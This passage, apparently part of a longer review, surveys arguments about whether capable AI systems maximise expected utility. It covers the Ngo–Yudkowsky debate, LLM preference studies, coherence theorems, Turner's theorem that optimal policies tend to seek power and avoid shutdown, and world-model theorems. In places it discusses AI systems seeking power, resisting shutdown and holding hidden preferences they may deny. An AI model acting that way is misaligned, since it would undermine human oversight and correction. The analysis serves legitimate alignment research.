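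The essay also describes a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. An apprentice who has only memorised the routine won't know what to do after dropping in an extra pebble. Someone who knows why the method works can repair it and adapt it when circumstances change. The deletion test is therefore also a rough check for depth as stability.

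But passing the test doesn't make the knowledge true. A medieval physician who believed that illness came from an imbalance of four bodily fluids could have forgotten every treatment in his books and derived bloodletting again from that principle. His beliefs were well connected and highly compressed, but they were false, and his patients died because of them. The conclusions a person regenerates also have to match the world, and Ngo wanted to know how anyone could check that they did.

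### Ngo asks for successful predictions

Ngo first asked how far the predictive successes of economics counted as evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky said the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution had shaped human brains for life on the savanna, and the same brains put people on the Moon. He thought this suggested that a simple underlying pattern, choosing actions for their results, had carried over to a completely new setting.

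Ngo answered that he was asking about successful predictions, not about evidence in general. Yudkowsky said there weren't many, because people had usually already made the theory's predictions for shallower reasons. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He imagined a critic complaining that everybody knew this, and replied that the critic fails to see how different things could have been, since without natural selection organisms could just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills.

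Ngo accepted that most of a powerful theory's consequences will be familiar. But biologists have used evolution to predict many things that nobody knew, and he thought expected utility theory should do the same if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky then predicted that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems would assign weights to features of outcomes and to the possible ways events could unfold. It would divide limited resources between conflicting plans by roughly multiplying those weights. Ngo replied that he had asked for predictions that had already succeeded.

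Yudkowsky added that people who want money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. This didn't persuade Ngo, who thought any theory can accommodate what we already know. In his view, people who see an elegant theory fit existing data tend to overestimate how strongly the data support it, and advance prediction is about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky objected that some theories fit the past better than others if one derives their consequences validly. Ngo said this was the point at issue, because he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's derivations were valid.

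At this stage Ngo said he was "pretty uncertain if expected utility theory is a deep or shallow theory", because in his experience deep theories give insight into many unexpected areas. Yudkowsky replied that there have so far been only two examples of general optimisers, natural selection and human beings. He said people can either reason from those two as carefully as possible, or claim to be too modest to do so and then rely on some unstated theory instead. But it seemed to Ngo that, with only two examples, it was a serious omission that nobody had used the theory to predict something new about either of them.

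Yudkowsky asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep theories too, and Ngo said they were and that all three had led to novel predictions. When Yudkowsky asked for an example from probability, Ngo named most applications of the central limit theorem. By this theorem, the sum of many small independent influences tends to follow a bell curve, so, for example, about 95% of people who toss a coin 100 times will get between 40 and 60 heads.

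In that case, Yudkowsky said, he should be allowed to count every algorithm that uses expected utility, including those for optimal stopping. In a standard problem of this kind, an employer interviews applicants one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. To maximize the chance of hiring the best applicant, the employer should reject roughly the first 37% and then take the next who beats all of them. Yudkowsky himself thought it "cheap and indeed invalid" to count such results, and irrelevant to what goes on inside an advanced AI. Ngo found them better than nothing but still unsatisfying, because they seemed to depend on shallower properties of the theory.

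Yudkowsky later explained in the comments that he and Ngo were partly talking about different things. The central limit theorem is mathematics, so no experiment with coins could refute it, but whether it applies to coins is an empirical question. He thought Ngo should ask how anyone knows that real agents come close to the abstraction of expected utility, rather than whether the abstraction is powerful. It would have been odd to ask Newton for impressive products of calculus before he applied it to the planets.

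Ngo's earlier worry was whether the abstraction means anything definite outside a few artificial cases. He compared it to using fluid dynamics as a theory of the economy. Money flows, and markets can be turbulent, but nobody can derive much from that. He also mentioned the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which its supporters can find confirmed almost anywhere. A novel prediction would help him tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor, much as an offer to bet shows whether people mean what they say.

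Another reader found this unreasonable. Once people understand how conservation of energy follows from the laws of physics not changing over time, they can hardly imagine a world like ours without it. The reader argued that a critic of such a theory should name a specific point where it fails, rather than take the shortcut of complaining generally about missing predictions. Ngo answered that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have proposed grand theories linking advanced AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and much else, and an outsider can't be expected to refute each one before doubting it.

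Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit since 1859 when general relativity accounted for it in 1915. Physicists still count this among the best evidence for the theory, because the equations gave 43 arcseconds per century and Einstein could not have adjusted them to give another number. So Yudkowsky is right that old facts can support a theory, but how much they support it depends on how easily the theory could have fitted other facts. Expected utility theory does badly by this standard when we apply it to human behaviour in general, because we can choose the utilities after seeing what people do, as with the bus and the taxi.

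One reader suggested that the successes of reinforcement learning should count in favor of expected utility theory, since the method is close to an engineering version of it. Ngo called the example helpful and said he would have to think about it. These successes are evidence that expected reward is a good quantity to train on. But programmers put it into the training algorithm, and the trained network doesn't have to calculate anything like it when it acts.

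Yudkowsky presented his view as less certain than physics. If this were thermodynamics, he said, there would be no debate. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who tries to work out which way is north without a proven theory of forests, and walks with less confidence than someone with a map. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky believed, so it was worth discussing the weaknesses of the theory that implied they were lost.

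### A prediction about bacteria

In the comments, John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, answered the request for a prediction with one about bacteria. He said he had seen no results on whether it was true.

A bacterium needs many substances, including ATP, the molecule in which cells carry energy. It can often turn a substance A into B and also turn B back into A, which is useful because its surroundings sometimes contain more of one and sometimes more of the other. With invented numbers, the two reactions might be

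A + 3 ATP → B

B → A + 1 ATP

A cell that starts with one unit of A and 10 ATP and runs both ends with one unit of A and 8 ATP, so it has used 2 ATP for no gain.

Wentworth predicts that at any moment we can assign a value to each substance such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Write *a*, *b* and *e* for the values of A, B and one ATP. The cell may run the first reaction only if

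*a* + 3*e* ≤ *b*

and the second only if

*b* ≤ *a* + *e*

If both run, then *a* + 3*e* ≤ *a* + *e*, so 2*e* ≤ 0, which no positive value for ATP satisfies. Since energy is useful to the cell, at least one of the reactions should be off, and the changing value of B determines which.

| Value of A | Value of B | Value of ATP | A + 3 ATP → B | B → A + 1 ATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 (B is scarce) | 1 | On: 5 in, 6 out | Off: 6 in, 3 out |
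| 2 | 4 | 1 | Off: 5 in, 4 out | Off: 4 in, 3 out |
| 2 | 2 (B is plentiful) | 1 | Off: 5 in, 2 out | On: 2 in, 3 out |

This is common sense for two reactions, but in a network of hundreds, a wasteful loop could run through a dozen steps without being obvious. Finding a single list of values that accounts for every active reaction would therefore be substantial.

An organism's choices about what to store for later can imply probabilities. Suppose a unit of body fat is worth 1 in a good season and 9 in a famine, and an animal behaves as if it were worth 3 now. That implies a 25% weight on famine, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. If another reserve is worth 2 in a good season and 6 in a famine, the animal should also treat it as worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. If the animal instead treats it as worth 5, it is putting a 75% weight on famine for this reserve but 25% for body fat, and it could do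 better by storing a different mixture of the two.

Wentworth added that if a cell did break the rule, biologists would probably discover that the apparent waste had a use. adamShimi objected that this sounded like a theory that no observation could refute. Another reader defended the reasoning with an example from physics. Someone who sees a heat engine that seems to exceed the theoretical maximum efficiency will look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics.

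Wentworth answered that the second step is also a prediction. If biologists examine the anomaly and find nothing new there, that would count heavily against expected utility theory. He also named some likely exceptions in advance. Cells may burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly to a signal, so he expected many violations in signalling networks and few in metabolism. Brown fat in newborn babies is a similar case, because it burns fuel only to produce heat, which looks wasteful unless the babies' need to stay warm is taken into account.

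The history of astronomy supports Wentworth, but it also shows how long such a search can take. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846. He then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's motion. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades and never found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory. Biologists would likewise need to say roughly how hard they will look for a hidden function before they accept that there is none.

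Ngo welcomed the prediction and thought that collecting more of them was among the most promising ways to settle the dispute. But even complete success would leave a large gap, because Yudkowsky's fears about AI require systems that plan. Bacteria don't plan, so they provide no evidence about such systems, and evolution by itself gives a reason to expect cells to use resources efficiently. Wentworth separates consistency from the pursuit of results for a similar reason. He thinks a system can fit a consistent set of values without selecting actions for their results, and that a system with plenty of resources can pursue results wastefully and inconsistently.

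### A true theory of the wrong subject

A prediction can fail when the theory behind it is correct. If you pour a litre of alcohol into a litre of water, you get slightly less than two litres, because the molecules fit into each other's gaps. One plus one is still two, but addition doesn't work for these volumes as it does for masses or sheep. We can only learn that by experiment.

Yudkowsky explains one of his own mistakes in this way. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that AI could advance very quickly through recursive self-improvement, with each system designing a better one. AI did advance quickly in the years that followed, but because companies trained networks with far more computing power, which worked much better than he had expected.

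Ngo took this as a warning that powerful abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky disagreed. He still thought his argument about self-improvement was right, but said it concerned something that hadn't yet become important. He compared it to a company that worries about how its app will cope with a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build it. The company's ideas about serving a million users may have been sound. He insisted that choosing the wrong subject teaches a different lesson from making a wrong argument about the right one.

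Ngo asked whether the difference between an incorrect argument and a correct argument about the wrong subject was mainly one of wording. He pointed out that anyone who uses the second kind to forecast events also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant. With that assumption included, the argument is incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such assumptions explicitly.

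Ngo then applied this to consequentialism. If someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising AI revolution was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the central issue, even without knowing what the revolution would be. Ngo suggested that another surprise might similarly lower confidence in the argument from expected utility. Yudkowsky granted that this was possible, but he compared counting on a particular surprise with particular benefits to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched.

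Both points are reasonable, and together they change how researchers should test expected utility theory. The mathematics is settled, but it is still unclear whether trained networks resemble the agents it describes. Researchers have begun to measure this.

### Whether language models have coherent preferences

In the most direct attempt so far, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 LLMs to choose between possible states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question offered two descriptions and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because models often favour the first option.

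They then looked for numbers that would account for the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a spread σ, and the probability that an LLM prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the LLM should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The better such numbers predict answers that the researchers held back, the more coherent the preferences.

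Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for an LLM that chose between each pair at random. The researchers also offered gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its results. Expected utility theory requires the two to be equal, and they were closer in more capable models. They were also close when the LLM had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, it valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election at roughly the average of its values for the possible candidates, weighted by the probabilities it gave them.

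The paper includes some evidence about behaviour beyond answering "A" or "B". When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option that had the highest utility for them more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. In 20 invented two-step scenarios, larger models tended to value an intermediate state according to what it was likely to lead to. This effect disappeared when they used unrealistic probabilities.

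Some of the inferred values were alarming. The researchers calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this figure by fitting a curve to GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives, and they note that the model may deny such a preference if someone asks directly.

These results fit part of Yudkowsky's prediction surprisingly well. He expected capable networks to weight outcomes and probabilities and combine them, and he said so years before anyone ran these tests. But he also expected the networks to use the combined weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. *Utility Engineering* barely examines that, since a model that answers "A" neither gives up nor receives anything.

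Much of the coherence also has a simpler explanation. People's writings agree that half a million dollars is better than ten, and that both are better than an asteroid strike. A network that has learned to reproduce common opinion will rank these consistently, whether or not the ranking affects anything else it does. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that larger models come to hold similar values because their training data overlaps. The evidence from open questions and internal activity is some evidence that the rankings do affect behavior, but at 60%, many choices still need another explanation.

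The method also makes some inconsistencies hard to see. If an LLM always answers "A", its stated preference reverses each time the researchers swap the options, and after averaging it looks indifferent between them. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate an underlying preference, but the final figures describe the averaged answers, which are more orderly than the individual ones.

One finding is evidence against the models being ideal agents. The researchers offered them $1,000 at once or a larger sum later, to measure how steeply they discounted delayed money. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do, and hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better. Suppose an agent divides the value of a sum that is *n* months away by 1 + 0.2*n*. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 next month, which is worth only $917 to it today. It also prefers $1,100 in 13 months, worth $306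 today, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $294. So it plans to wait for the larger sum, but 12 months later it prefers the $1,000. If larger models imitate people more faithfully, they may pick up this inconsistency along with the coherent preferences.

### Whether capable models fail coherently

A year later, other researchers came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times, in most of their tests, and split its errors into two parts:

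error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. They define the model's *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Here is how this works for three imaginary models that each answer twice when the correct answer is 10.

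| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 and 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The real experiments used related formulas suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

On questions where the models reasoned for longer, a larger share of their error came from variance. Such questions are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were again more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers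 to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging many answers reduced the variance, as basic statistics would suggest. They note that an AI acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again. They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a blog post about the work, they wrote that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder.

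Critics objected mainly to the word *incoherence*. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that it is very misleading for the paper to switch between its technical definition of the word and the ordinary meaning. For example, the model in the last row of the table is much more accurate than the one that always answers 13, but it gets the worst possible score for incoherence because the score ignores how large the errors are. A reader of RobertM's post commented that the measure has little or no connection to whether a system reasons incoherently.

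RobertM also thinks that the experiments could not have supported conclusions about future alignment, whatever the results. The paper gives good reason to agree, because its tasks have clear correct answers and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that if developers trained a model on a badly chosen objective, bias towards that objective would come to dominate as the model improved. Yudkowsky is concerned about exactly that kind of case, which a test of whether a model can answer science questions would not reveal.

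Other criticisms concern the inference from the data. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would explain the same results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the central observation but holds that the measure adds together failures with different causes and remedies. The comparison of long and short attempts is also open to doubt, since a model may reason for longer because it is already unsure, which would make the length a symptom of the scatter rather than its cause.

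The paper also reuses a 2023 survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI systems by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* says that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, sent the survey to his friends, and finds the arguments around it too weak to support his conclusions. The respondents may also just know more about a clever person's inner conflicts than about an ant's.

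The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *Utility Engineering* measured models' stated preferences, and *The Hot Mess of AI* measured how consistently models fail at tasks. A beginner at chess always prefers winning to losing but still loses in a different way each time. Expected utility theory requires consistent preferences, and inconsistent play isn't evidence against them. But inconsistency matters for Yudkowsky's broader claim, because a system that can't follow a plan over many steps is less dangerous whatever it prefers.

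In a closer test of Yudkowsky's prediction, researchers would give an AI agent a fixed budget to divide among projects with different payoffs and chances of success. They could then check whether one set of weights accounts for the agent's choices, and whether the same weights still work when the projects change. They would also need current systems, since the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and his prediction was about networks that can solve many new kinds of problem.

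## Theorems meant to hold for any capable agent

Theorems in agent foundations are meant to hold for every agent that meets their conditions, whereas measurements of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 apply to those models and perhaps to similar ones. The best-known theorems are about consistent preferences, the pursuit of power, internal models of the world, and concepts that different minds share.

### Money pumps and what they prove

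Alignment researchers take expected utility theory seriously in large part because of arguments that an agent who departs from it will lose something. The simplest is the money pump. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays $1 for each trade, it will want to make every trade but lose $3 each time a trader takes it around the cycle.

Decision theorists call such behaviour a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Refusing every trade would have left the agent with the same goods and all its money. Many writers on AI safety generalise from this case, holding that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility, and that a sufficiently advanced AI won't pursue them. They conclude that such an AI will maximise expected utility.

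The theorem they usually have in mind is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
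- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y when the remaining probability goes to the same Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The main idea of the proof is to measure every outcome against the best and the worst. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. If the agent finds a weekend by the sea exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the weekend has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us replace the weekend with that gamble wherever it occurs. A coin toss between the weekend and the worst outcome is then as good as a gamble with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst, and 0.35 is the expected utility of the toss.

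This theorem is not about losing money. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the results that people cite for the general claim and found that none of them states it. Several, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve dominated strategies, since they show how a bookmaker can exploit someone with inconsistent probabilities, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also deals with dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

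The link between avoiding losses and maximising utility therefore depends on money-pump arguments, and Thornley thinks these fail for Completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still can't choose after the dollar is added, they have a *preferential gap*, which Completeness forbids.

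A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album in place of the egg and a dollar, then offering the egg alone in place of the album. An agent with no preference between egg and album might accept both offers and lose the dollar. Thornley points out that it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone. This refusal never goes against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. He proves that the policy works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can think ahead.

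One commenter on Thornley's post said he would need to argue more convincingly against Completeness and against other ways of constructing such bets. Others thought he had defined "coherence theorem" too strictly. A looser definition would include any result that connects a way of avoiding self-inflicted losses with a kind of consistency. That is a fair complaint about his title, but Completeness still needs an argument, and the usual money pump isn't one. The policy does have a drawback, because the agent has to remember what it turned down, and its choice between the egg and the album depends on earlier offers.

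Researchers could look for preferential gaps in an LLM by finding two options it wavers between, adding a small benefit to one, and checking whether it still wavers. The method of *Utility Engineering* wouldn't easily reveal a gap. If an LLM wavers between the album and the egg both with and without the dollar, the fitted model can account for this by giving the album a wide spread of utility.

### Whether maximising utility rules anything out

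Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He argued that even if an agent does maximise expected utility, knowing this may reveal nothing about how it behaves.

A robot that drives into the same wall all day can be described as maximising utility perfectly. We can define a utility function over complete histories of the world, with a value of 1 if the robot makes exactly the movements it does make and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. The victim of the money pump can maximise utility too, if it values a history in which it trades in circles. We count its $3 as a loss because we assume that it cares about what it owns and not about how it came to own it.

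This matters for AI safety because people use the theorem to argue that advanced systems will pursue goals and resist shutdown, and a robot that drives into a wall does neither.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. By goal-directed she means that a system consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She argues that coherence creates a pressure towards such behaviour, rather than strictly implying it. Such a pressure might arise because a system that notices it is wasting something it wants has a reason to stop.

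But the robot at the wall wastes nothing by its own standard. The pressure leads to worrying behaviour only if the system already cares about states of the world, such as whether a program works or who controls a bank account. That assumption is plausible for systems trained to complete tasks, but it comes from how companies use AI, not from the theorem.

Coherence does have consequences when outcomes are restricted in this way. Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) begins with a computer program that stores earlier results to avoid recalculating them. Suppose each number in a sequence is the sum of the two before it. If the program has stored 5, 8 and 14 as successive numbers, at least one must be wrong, whatever the program is for. An agent that stores estimates of how good situations are can fail similarly. If it values being at the station at 10, and it can certainly get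 there from home with a loss of 2, it should value being at home at 8 or more.

Training might remove such errors. In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, strong enough optimisation will eliminate any inconsistency that hurts performance and is easy to detect. This depends on what the optimisation penalises. Nobody exploits an LLM's circular preferences through a series of trades during pretraining, so pretraining doesn't directly penalise them. The largest models rarely have such preferences, but this may have more to do with consistent opinions in the training text than with the pressure Yudkowsky describes.

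### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Many alignment researchers expect agents with very different goals to seek resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. Sceptics reply that this attributes human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Their theorem is about a *Markov decision process*, an environment with a finite number of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

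Suppose a patient robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it can settle in the workshop or in the garden. It will stay wherever it ends up for so long that only the reward there matters. We can assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so going left is optimal for two reward functions and going right is optimal for the other four.

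The proof works by swapping rewards. For any reward function that makes shutdown best, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and the workshop makes going right best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour right as favour left. The functions that make the garden best add to those favouring right, giving it a clear majority. Turner and colleagues extend the argument to any environment where the options on one side contain a copy of those on the other. If the robot could settle in 1,000 places on the right, shutdown would be optimal for only one in 1,001 of the ways to distribute distinct rewards.

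They also define how much power a state *s* gives an agent:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards for a given reward function, with later rewards discounted. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can't influence. E takes the average over many reward functions, and the fraction at the front converts the total into an amount per step. Suppose each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the robot has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward. When it can choose between workshop and garden, it has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

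Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the game's rules of movement but ignore its score. A player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of others. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future therefore avoids the ghost for most reward functions, even though hardly any of these functions resemble the real score.

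However, an action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In an example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The measures differ because POWER averages the value attainable under each reward function, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many reward functions favour it, not on how strongly.

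The main difficulty is applying the theorem to trained systems. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation. They still expected their main conclusions to generalise. Turner later came to doubt that the theorem has much bearing on trained systems.

There are good reasons to doubt that the theorem applies to real systems. It describes which behaviour would be best for a given reward function, but a network trained on rewards needn't try to maximise them, just as it needn't calculate expected utilities. An LLM has also learned much of its behaviour from human writing before it is trained on any rewards. And "most" in the theorem gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, but developers don't choose among these at random. They could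 give the highest reward to shutting down when a person asks. To apply the counting argument to real systems, researchers would need to count the networks that training is likely to produce, which is much harder than counting reward functions.

### What competence reveals about an agent's model of the world

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model of it. Programs that learn to act without explicitly building such a model have since become very successful. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to prove that these programs must still acquire one if they are flexible enough.

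Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that still makes good decisions after something in its environment changes. They measure how good its decisions are by its *regret*, the difference between its expected value and an optimal agent's. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. They also assume that its decisions don't affect the environment, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like.

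Suppose an agent looks at a barometer before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A child turns the needle down by hand, and the agent knows this. If the agent has learned only that low readings and rain occur together, it will take the umbrella for no reason. To keep its regret low, it needs to know that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather.

The proof infers the agent's knowledge from its decisions. Suppose that carrying the umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 20%. An experimenter has a machine that makes rain and gradually raises the share of days on which it runs. If an optimal agent starts to carry the umbrella when the machine runs on one day in nine, the total chance of rain at that point must be 20%. The natural chance on the other eight days is then 10%, since 1/9 + 8/9 × 10% = 20%. Repeating the procedure with lower air pressure changes this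 inferred chance, but repeating it with the barometer needle turned by hand doesn't.

With enough such changes and mixtures of changes, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct the causes of everything that affects the agent's success, along with their probabilities. The reconstruction is exact for optimal agents in almost all environments. If the agent has some regret, the errors grow roughly in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. But the theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and no real system has passed such a test.

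*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers changes of goal instead. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It is fully observable, its rules don't change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching a series of states in order, or completing either of two such series. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest series. The agent's success rate on every goal up to depth *n* must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate.

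The world model in this theorem is a list of probabilities for what each action leads to in each state. For a true probability P, someone who observes only the agent's choices can make an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The left side is the error of the estimate. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5 and the outcome is hardest to predict, and it falls to zero when the outcome is certain. The factor *n* − 1 tightens the bound for agents capable of longer goals, so the models extracted from them are more accurate. The factor 1 − δ loosens the bound for agents that fail more often.

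| True probability P | Goal depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

At depth 2 the bound is useless, because every possible estimate is within 0.5 of a true probability of 0.5. At depth 101 the estimate is correct to within 7.5 percentage points, and even an agent with half the best possible success rate reveals the probability to within 10 points. In the last row the error may be larger than the probability. So a capable agent might know nothing about an event that happens once in a hundred attempts, which is a serious gap if that event is an accident.

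The proof again uses the point where the agent switches from one choice to the other. Suppose a lever works 70% of the time and the agent has to pull it ten times. The agent achieves its goal if it presses a red button first and the lever then works at most *k* times, or if it presses a blue button first and the lever then works more than *k* times. Its choice of button shows which result it considers more likely. With *k* = 6, an agent that knows the lever presses blue, because the chance of at most six successes is only 35%. With *k* = 7, that chance rises to 62%, so it presses red. The switch at 7 out of 10 reveals the 70%. An agent with a δ of 0.1 must switch at the same point, while one with a δ of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 6 to 8.

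An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. To choose between two levers, for example, it has to know which one works more often, but not whether the better one works 60% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals reveals nothing definite about the probabilities.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that break the theorem's premises. The agents learned from random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, and each failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was far simpler than the internet.

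Shah's objection doesn't apply here because the goals come from outside, so nobody can invent a utility function afterwards to fit the behaviour. Richens and colleagues also note that the premise assumes competence, which is easier to measure than rationality.

But the premise already contains much of the conclusion. The goals in the proof are bets on how often an action will work, so we should expect an agent that bets well to know the odds. The result is interesting because ordinary competence at long tasks might include enough of these bets for the theorem to apply, though nobody has shown that the tasks people give to LLMs do. The theorem shows that someone could recover the probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses its model to plan.

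Papers that cite the result can easily omit these conditions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model that simulates environments for AI agents, presents the theorem as a proof that general-purpose agents need a world model. "World model" is also a loose term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict future actions as well as observations. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent needs any of these as a separate component, because any agent it applies to already has the relevant information.

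Theorists are trying to relax the conditions. The 2025 proof applies only when the agent can observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that can observe only part of it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) seeks similar results for robust decisions under uncertainty.

### When two minds must share a concept

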